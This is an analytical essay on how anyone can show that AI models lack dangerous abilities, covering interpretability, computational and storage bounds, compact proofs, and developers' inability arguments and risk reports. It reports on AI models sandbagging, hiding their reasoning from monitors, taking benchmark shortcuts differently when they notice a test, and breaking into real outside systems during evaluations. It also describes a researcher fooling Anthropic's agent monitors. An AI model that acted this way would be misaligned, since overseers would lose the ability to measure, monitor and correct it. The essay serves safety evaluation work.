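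Delisle and Tan also compared SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points and found that they typically shared only about half their features. An evaluator who finds no feature for toxins in one SAE might therefore find one in another. Some of the unexplained activity may be noise that the model never uses, but nobody yet knows how much.

### Decomposing the weights

Activations are the results of a model's computation, and an SAE says little about how the weights produce them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take apart the weights themselves. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a small language model into simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output:

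W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + remainder

A helper network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token. Training then requires the model's output to stay about the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly switched off, including the most damaging combinations that an adversarial search finds. Without this requirement, researchers could reproduce the model perfectly by inventing a separate piece for every training text, but the resulting lookup table would not explain how the model works on new text.

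The decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, 205 of which are needed for a typical token. Bushnaq and colleagues measure how much of the model the decomposition accounts for by finding the point in training when the original model predicted text as well as the decomposition does.

| What they ran, leaving out the remainder | Equivalent point in the original's training |
|---|---|
| All the pieces | 82% |
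| The needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 8–12% |

The low percentages exaggerate how much worse these versions perform, because a model improves quickly early in training and slowly later. Average loss rose from 2.71 for the original to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the needed pieces, and these versions wrote text mostly similar to the original's. But the decomposition could still miss the ability that a model is claimed to lack. The list of needed pieces isn't fully reliable either, since a longer adversarial search still found supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

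This is probably the most complete account so far of how a whole language model's weights work, but it falls far short of what is needed to support a claim that a model can't do something. The model has 67 million parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has more than 1,700 times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the tables that convert tokens into activations and back, which hold more than half of the smaller model's parameters. They traced only a few behaviours by hand, such as choosing between "his" and "her" and closing brackets, and they haven't yet explained how the pieces interact in the nonlinear parts of the network. A formal proof of inability based on such an account would require still more.

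The decomposition also shows the risk of searching a model one component at a time. The pieces that control attention typically span several heads, so a researcher who examined each head separately could miss a computation that the heads carry out together.

### Abilities with no mechanism of their own

A pocket calculator has no circuit for mortgages, but anyone who knows the formula can use it to work out a monthly payment. Even someone who understood every circuit would be wrong to say the calculator is no use for mortgages.

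Language models combine general skills, and hacking draws mostly on the skills of ordinary programming, so it may have no separate mechanism for researchers to find. Some of what the model needs may also come from outside its weights, such as a manual that a user pastes in or a debugger that a scaffold supplies. In the discussion under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 forum post, one participant worries that even if researchers understood a model almost completely, nobody would know what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense individually.

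The premise that an ability needs its own mechanism is more plausible for arbitrary facts. A model that can recite a safe's eight-digit code without seeing it in the prompt must store the code somehow. Researchers would still have to find where it is stored, and they could build a probe for the code only if they already knew it.

### Whether interpretability can be reliable enough

Neel Nanda, who wrote the post, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide them for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. His subject is deception, but much of his reasoning also applies to missing abilities. Superposition and the errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions, and proving a negative is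 especially hard. He asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" and questions whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough. He thinks it is rarely reasonable to be highly confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This is clever because it would remove any unknown mechanism instead of trying to prove that none exists. But another participant estimated that current explanations cover only tiny parts of models and account for 20% to 50% of what happens in those parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' results also suggest that a model built from only the identified pieces performs much worse. Even without the unexplained part, the remaining skills could still combine into something dangerous.

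Nanda's team has since moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods that researchers can check on today's models (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda 2025). He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. According to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

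Nanda himself gives the best reply to his pessimism, which is that interpretability can be useful without being reliable on its own, provided that its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. In the earlier example, failed behavioural tests lowered the chance that a model was capable of a task from 10% to about 2.2%. Researchers might then search inside the model with a method that misses half of all abilities but never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, and the method's misses are independent of the tests' misses, the chance falls to 1.1%. If the method misses every ability that the tests missed, the chance stays at 2.2%.

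Behavioural tests and searches of a model's internals are most likely to fail independently when the model underperforms on purpose, because it controls its answers but would probably find it much harder to control the activations that a probe reads. They are most likely to fail together on an ability that nobody has thought to look for, because evaluators who can't imagine a skill won't write a test for it, collect labelled examples for a probe, or recognise the right feature in an inventory of 70,000.

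## Limits that can be proved mathematically

People can miss an ability that a model has, whether they test the model or examine its internals. A few upper bounds avoid this problem because they follow from the model's structure, such as its number of parameters or layers, and so hold no matter who looks for the ability. These bounds help a safety case only if they are low enough to rule out the dangerous task, and most are not.

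### How much a model can store

A model with N parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bN) possible settings, so they can't hold more than bN bits of information, whatever the training method. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, which limits a billion-parameter model to 2 gigabytes.

Trained models seem to hold much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts that contained a known amount of information. Each fact had the same form as "the capital of the USA is Washington D.C." The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits made no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the figure to 0.7.

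Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which a model can predict only by memorising it. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on larger and larger datasets. The amount each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Both figures are measurements, not theorems. They show how much particular training methods stored in particular networks, and a better method might store more. They also vary between designs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' procedure with another family of small transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the likely range and uses it to estimate the size of closed models from the facts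 they can recall.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A terabyte database is more than 2,000 times as large, so the model can't have memorised it unless the data are extremely repetitive. The theorem alone is enough to show this, since a terabyte is also 500 times the 2-gigabyte ceiling. But a ten-page laboratory protocol takes up perhaps 30 kilobytes, which would fit in about 67,000 parameters, or 0.007% of the model. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it would still need only 0.03%.

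A storage limit also doesn't show which facts the model lacks. A safe's random eight-digit code contains about 26.6 bits, so at 3.6 bits per parameter the model could hold the codes of at most 135 million safes. If its training data listed a billion such codes, it would lack at least 86% of them, but the owner of one safe couldn't tell whether the model had theirs. Filtering a particular fact out of the training data is better evidence that the model lacks it, although a user can still paste the fact into the prompt.

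### What a model can compute in one pass

A model runs its layers once, in a forward pass, to produce each token. The number of layers stays the same however long the prompt is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) derived a precise limit from this fact using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

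TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in TC0, if the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

Sorting a list and multiplying two numbers are both in TC0, but following long chains of deduction probably isn't. Suppose a prompt contains many rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the model has to work out whether a certain conclusion follows. A longer list of rules may require a longer chain of deductions, while the model's depth stays fixed. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer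 can solve this deduction problem perfectly in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the result holds only for large enough inputs. They don't say how large, so a transformer might still solve every case that fits in its context window. The consequences are also mostly about solving a problem perfectly, whereas an attacker may need the model to succeed only once.

Real models also fail at tasks far below this limit. A reader commenting on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a Redwood Research study, reports that GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably spot multiples of 7 during a countdown without writing out its reasoning, even for numbers below 100. A small lookup table is enough for this task, so the model's structure can't explain the failure.

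### Reasoning in writing

The TC0 result doesn't cover models that read their own earlier output, as a language model does whenever it writes more than one token. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) starts from earlier results on how much computing power this adds. A transformer that writes t tokens of reasoning can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t steps. A Turing machine can simulate that transformer in roughly t² steps, if t is at least the length of the input.

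From this they prove that a larger reasoning budget always allows a transformer to solve more problems. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens of reasoning but not with n, where n is the input's length. So for every fixed budget, there are problems a transformer can't solve within it. Unlike the claim about deduction, this result needs no unproved assumption. But the proof shows only that such problems exist, and nobody has shown that any dangerous task is among them.

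Counting operations sometimes gives a more useful upper bound. A model that performs 10^12 operations per token and writes a million tokens performs 10^18 operations in total. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even at one operation per guess, the model's chance of finding the key by trying values is about 3 in 10^21. This limits what the model can do with a stated number of operations, but it covers only one method, and a flaw in the encryption could make guessing unnecessary. Tools can also easily increase the number of operations, because a model can write a short program and leave another computer to run it for a week.

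The limit on a single pass is more useful for claims about what a model can do without writing its reasoning down. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens. The limit remains even if a model is trained to skip its written reasoning or given meaningless filler tokens to process. This is a rare case where the claim that a model can't do something "after any training" is both true and informative.

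### How much reasoning fits in one pass

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They count the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable token and the next. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs at the same time. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and a text of T tokens, they get

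depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length adds 20 steps. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter version at its own maximum length is 4,490 steps.

These are true upper bounds, which are rare in this field. Any circuit that computes the same function as the model gives an upper bound on the number of serial steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't have to find the shallowest one. But nobody knows how many serial steps a given dangerous task needs, and a model can do a lot in 11,662 steps when each may involve billions of parallel operations. The bounds also depend on the model's design. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one token to the next, depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Depth has no limit if a model keeps a memory that people can't read.

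Actual performance can improve a lot while the structural limit hardly changes. Redwood Research's study estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without written reasoning. Redwood describes the result as a lower bound. According to the forum post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, earlier models managed tasks of 2 to 3 minutes and the figure doubled about once a year, but early results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested 30 minutes. At the old rate, that increase would have taken more than three years.

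The post's author suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems, and so wrote new ones. Several started from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The versions differed in how they identified the city.

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
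|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

The author estimates that Astra's limit is roughly four or five steps of this kind and Sol's is two or three. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers repeatedly, which may give it more chances to recall a fact, but its serial depth is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So the structural limit can't have held the earlier models to a few minutes, and an evaluator who assumed it did would have set the upper bound too low by a factor of ten.

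Limits on hidden reasoning hardly affect misuse, because an attacker can let the model write as much as it likes. They matter more for the risk that a model might scheme without leaving a written trace. The post's author guesses that simple sandbagging needs at most about three steps, which Astra can already manage, and that escaping its developer's control would need many more. Outsiders often can't check a closed model's design, so Redwood has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their models allow. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* contains a working measure.

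### Limits that assumed a false hypothesis

Other results concern the computation needed for attention, the operation that compares each token with the others. For n tokens, this takes about n² comparisons. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that a much faster approximation exists if the numbers are small enough, but not if they are slightly larger. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2023) also finds that attention needs quadratic time. These results affect claims that a model cannot do something only through an attacker's budget, since a faster method would let the attacker run the model on longer texts for the same money.

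Both papers assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every clause in a formula holds, where each clause has at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. According to SETH, no fixed improvement, such as 2^(0.99n), is possible for every k. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that, for any fixed k, takes about

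2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so SETH is false. Anthropic independently announced a refutation in the same month. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this doesn't make the results that relied on SETH false. It removes one reason to believe them.

The attention results have another possible basis. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) explains that the proofs use the Orthogonal Vectors problem. The problem is to decide whether two lists, each of n strings of zeros and ones, contain a pair of strings, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. If solving this problem takes about n² steps, the attention results still hold.

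*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that this conjecture is still open and that the new algorithms aren't known to help with it. But SETH was a major reason to believe it. Much of the remaining evidence is that people have looked for a faster method for decades without finding one, which is the same kind of evidence as a long run of failed attempts to elicit an ability. Such evidence can mislead in mathematics too. Many researchers had thought that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, needed about n² steps. Other researchers solved it in n^1.9992 steps, also in October 2026.

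Researchers have proposed replacements for the lost hypotheses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) revives a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out algorithms that decide in 2^(n^0.99) steps whether a formula with three variables per clause is satisfiable. Many lower bounds can still be derived from it in the usual way, but it is too weak to support the quadratic lower bound for attention. Through the standard reduction, an n^1.99 algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would give a 2^(0.995n) algorithm for satisfiability, which the 1990 hypothesis allows. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) instead derives the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from a new assumption.

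| Limit | Unproved assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| One pass can solve only problems in TC0 | None | None |
| One pass can't perfectly solve long deductions | TC0 is smaller than P | None |
| A larger reasoning budget solves more problems | None | None |
| Attention needs quadratic time | Originally SETH, now Orthogonal Vectors | Weaker support |

Some lower bounds never depended on such an assumption, but they apply to much weaker systems than current models. In *Strassen Attention*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) proved limits for single-layer transformers that hold even if the transformers compute with infinitely precise numbers. Chukhin proved that Orthogonal Vectors is hard for constant-depth circuits made of AND and OR gates, which are weaker than the threshold circuits that describe a transformer.

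According to Chukhin, nobody has proved that any problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs a general circuit whose number of gates grows faster than the input's length. Proving that a large model can't do some practical task, however much text it generates, would probably need mathematics that doesn't exist yet.

The refutation also shows that such results may mean little in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no gain on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

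### Proofs about specific weights

All these limits apply to every model of a given design. A proof about one model's weights could give a much tighter limit. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 tiny transformers. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

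Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy, but an upper bound would take the same form. A proof that a model fails at least 99.9% of the time also shows that it succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. Each of their proofs contains a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design, and a record of that calculation for the specific model.

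The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64^4 ≈ 17 million inputs. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. A model attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. They could then show that if a model handles certain inputs with at most three different numbers correctly, it must also handle the related inputs with four. This left far fewer cases to check.

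| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how the model attends and copies | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder approximations | About 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee quickly, because the researchers have to assume that whatever they can't explain does the most harm possible. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each shift an output by one unit in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 10 units, but the proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues found that such errors also compound when one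 part feeds into another, until the guarantee is worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel out in practice.

Proving that a language model cannot do something would face the same problem at a much larger scale. gpt-oss-120b has about 14 million times as many parameters as one of these transformers, and interpretability research has not come close to explaining a model of that size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up papers. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of how a model works, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, which might scale better but would no longer give a guarantee.

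Fine-tuning also changes the weights. The general argument still applies to the new weights, but someone has to repeat the calculation, and an attacker who retrains a stolen model won't do that for the developer. To cover this case, the proof would have to hold for all weights the attacker could reach within their budget.

### Why "helps build a weapon" has no formula

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. This is still true now that AI systems can find proofs that experts had missed and computers can check them. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" can be written in one line of mathematics, but whether an output helps someone build a weapon depends on facts outside the model, such as what the reader already knows, what equipment they have, and whether the instructions would work in a real laboratory. The same page about growing bacteria might be useless to an expert, decisive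 for a novice, and harmless in the hands of a brewer. A user could also spread a request over twenty conversations, none of which would be harmful by itself.

A developer could let a classifier define harm, because a classifier is a mathematical function. The theorem would then be about the classifier's verdicts, and would not cover dangerous text that the classifier marks as safe. The developer would also have to choose which prompts the theorem covers. Gross and colleagues' theorems concern average performance over a stated distribution of inputs, but an attacker chooses the prompts that work best. A proof that a model gives a harmful answer to at most one prompt in a billion offers little protection if an attacker can find that prompt.

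Narrower properties are easier to write down. For example, "no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model output this DNA sequence" is precise. But the statement could still be true if the model wrote the sequence backwards, and the user would only have to reverse the letters to recover it.

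## How developers and evaluators argue inability today

Nobody has proved that a large language model lacks a dangerous ability. Companies that release these models argue that they lack such abilities by citing tests the models failed, comparisons with weaker models, trends and the companies' own judgement. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) drew up a template for combining such evidence before it changed its name in February 2025.

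### AISI's template

In AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, spell out the argument that people make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template deals with cyber attacks, and the argument has five steps:

1. Divide the total risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. One example is a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
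2. Concentrate on the easiest of these, because a model that can't do the easiest harmful things very likely can't do harder ones.
3. Represent each risk model by proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag puzzles, and justify the choice with expert opinion or baseline experiments.
4. Test the model on the proxies, either automatically or in trials that measure how much it helps people.
5. Explain why the tests were sufficient, for example by showing that the testers followed best practice against sandbagging and poor elicitation.

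Concentrating on the easiest risk models works only if people can tell what a model will find easy, and their ratings are a rough guide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the strongest GPT-5.6 model solved 5 of 44 hacking challenges that the security company Irregular had rated easy (11%) and 10 of 77 that it had rated medium (13%). The difference between those rates could easily be chance, but a tester who had skipped the medium challenges would have missed 10 of the model's 15 successes.

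The last step is the hardest to support, because following best practice doesn't show how often that practice misses an ability. Results from locked models could help to measure this. Evaluators have also asked developers for information that only developers hold. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

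AISI considers the template good enough for systems with low capabilities, but warns that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach a threshold. Suppose a task becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and the combined error from unrepresentative tests, a badly placed threshold, and sandbagging is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. A model that scores 20 then has about a 0.4% chance of really being over the threshold, and one that scores 50 has about a 25% chance. The true chances are probably higher, because poor elicitation and sandbagging only make scores too low.

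For more capable systems, AISI expects developers to argue from safeguards as well. It expects such arguments to usually still include a claim of inability, for instance that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

### What GPT-5.6 failed to do

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the strongest. OpenAI treats all three as High in hacking and applies the matching safeguards, so it needs an upper bound only at the next threshold, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

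Capture-the-flag challenges can no longer provide that bound. OpenAI had picked 63 that an earlier model rarely solved, and Sol scored 96.7% on them. OpenAI therefore relies largely on an internal test called VulnLMP. The model receives the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and a scaffold that lets it pursue many leads in parallel for days. A crash counts only as a lead. To get credit for more than that, the model has to produce reproducible results, and a verifier it doesn't control has to confirm the effect.

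Sol found credible memory flaws in hardened software, and in some cases it gained partial control over what the program disclosed, changed or ran next. It gained this kind of control through one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to cause a crash. It never produced a working full-chain exploit, which would link such steps into a complete attack. OpenAI attributes the failure to poor judgement about which leads to pursue further and how to turn a crash into control of the program.

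Readers can apply the rule of three to the tests that Irregular and AISI ran, but not to VulnLMP, because OpenAI's account of it doesn't give the number of runs.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy to hard | Find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 19 of 188 | 11 of 193 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | The same, at the highest difficulty | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
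| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Reach step 21 of 23 on a network with more defences | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Nine failures on the elite challenges are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 28%. Sol failed all ten attempts at Doing Life, which is compatible with a rate of up to 26%, and it got within two steps of the end on three of them. AISI also cautioned that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones, so Sol's successes are less alarming and its failures are slightly stronger evidence of inability.

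OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound on Sol's ability, but later uses results of the same kind to rule out Critical capability. Both can be true only if Sol's unseen ability is smaller than the gap between its measured ability and the Critical threshold. That gap looks large, because Critical requires exploits for many hardened systems and Sol completed none. But Sol's main shortfall was judgement about where to focus its effort, and a better scaffold or a human partner might supply some of that.

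OpenAI says that Sol produced no such exploit "in standard configurations", so the claim doesn't cover a version with further training. OpenAI had such a version in August, and *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could chain them to corrupt memory and escape the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. This suggests that the July claim depended heavily on nobody helping the model, but it doesn't refute the claim, because people took part and Critical requires a model to work without them.

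OpenAI argues that Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol on proxies such as the capture-the-flag set, so whatever rules out Critical for Sol also rules it out for them. It had compared gpt-oss with o3 in the same way. It could not use this argument for its next model, Astra. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. That was about five weeks after the GPT-5.6 card.

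### Anthropic's move to overall risk

Under a policy built on capability thresholds, a developer has to decide whether each new model has crossed them, and deciding that it hasn't is a claim of inability. Anthropic came to distrust these decisions, and in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. The reports would meet the standard attached to AI R&D-4, a threshold for automated AI research, so compliance would no longer depend on what the company called "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

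This makes the yes-or-no finding matter less. If a developer already does what the threshold requires, wrongly judging a model to be below it does no harm, and wrongly judging it to be above only creates some extra work. In biology, OpenAI similarly treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as High as a precaution. GPT-5.6 exceeded the indicative level on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative.

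Anthropic then applied the idea more widely in its Risk Report of February 2026. The report estimates the catastrophic risk from the company's models in several categories, considering both what the models can do and the measures that limit the danger. Anthropic plans to repeat the exercise every three to six months. Anthropic (2025) had piloted this kind of argument on Claude Opus 4 and found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, highly reliable work and evasion of detection, but less against other harms.

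An overall judgement of risk still includes claims of inability, as AISI predicted. Each claim can be less certain than a finding that has to decide the matter alone, because it is only part of the support for the judgement. The August 2026 report also still uses thresholds, with updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

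Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers its models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall. One part deals with misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The first claim in that part, in section 2.7, is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and limit a model's behaviour. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and carry out harmful actions without Anthropic noticing.

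Much of the later argument depends on this claim. Set out in order, it runs roughly as follows.

| Step | Kind of evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Repeated failure on tests of concealment |
| If they were severely misaligned, there would probably be signs | Experiments on models that Anthropic deliberately made misaligned |
| Anthropic has seen no signs that serious | Alignment tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models |
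| A catastrophic plan would require a model to get many things right | Judgement about what current models can do |
| A model would probably need several attempts, and monitors would catch one | The coverage and reliability of monitoring |

Anthropic is in effect treating the lack of evidence that a model has a capability as evidence that it doesn't. This is legitimate if evidence of the capability would probably have turned up had the model had it, and the claim about covert capabilities is meant to establish that.

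Other developers have tested concealment directly. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out and use facts about its own deployment, and whether it can reason about oversight and get round it. A model would need both abilities to scheme. Google DeepMind argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, and it applied this argument to its Gemini models at the time. OpenAI measures whether a model can shape its written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 1.3% of reasoning texts about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

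A model that was good at concealment and wanted to hide it would fail a test of concealment on purpose, and the result would look the same as a real inability. Tests of hacking have this problem only in part, because a tester can train a model on hacking and check whether its score rises. Nobody has a reliable set of examples of successful concealment to train on. The results are therefore strongest for models that are still too weak to fake a failure, but a model could also fake its result on any test of whether it is that weak.

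METR (2026) used a person in place of the model. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This conclusion assumes that a model has to plan such an attack in text that monitors can read, so it becomes weaker as models get better at reasoning without writing.

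Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes (section 2.16.1) and that relevant capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale (section 2.16.2). The second limitation matters because Anthropic relies partly on earlier models that it trained in similar ways.

A small experiment from November suggests that such sudden changes do occur. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, took it 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from only one environment. Noticing a test also falls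 far short of defeating oversight. Still, anyone extrapolating from Fable 5.1 would have expected the line to make little difference to Fable 5.2. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Incidents at Anthropic cast more doubt on the step from "there would be signs" to "we would have seen them." During hacking evaluations, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. A letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest case Anthropic had disclosed dated from April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking for such cases two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar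 failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. Serious misbehaviour could therefore go unnoticed for months when nobody was looking for it, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own records the whole time. Because the evidence was there to find, the delay doesn't show that any model was good at hiding.

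Seeing no misbehaviour is stronger evidence against misalignment if Anthropic would probably have noticed any. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Seeing nothing lowers that to 1.1% if Anthropic had a 90% chance of noticing, but only to 5.3% if it had a 50% chance. The wider search makes the 90% figure more plausible for behaviour that leaves obvious traces, such as web addresses in a transcript. It helps less with sandbagging on safety research, which leaves no such trace. Anthropic's misaligned test models also provide little help here, because their misbehaviour was not subtle. Anthropic became less confident in this part of the argument after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

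### METR's reviews in 2026

METR reviewed several of these claims over the year, and its reasons for accepting them changed.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed the February report's claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's test tasks had become too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR added that AI could contribute to the danger by substantially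 speeding up research, well before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the release, its own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The lack of reports is useful evidence because many people had reason to try, and they used far more methods than one team of testers could. But this evidence becomes available only after a model is in use, so a developer can't cite it when deciding whether to release the model.

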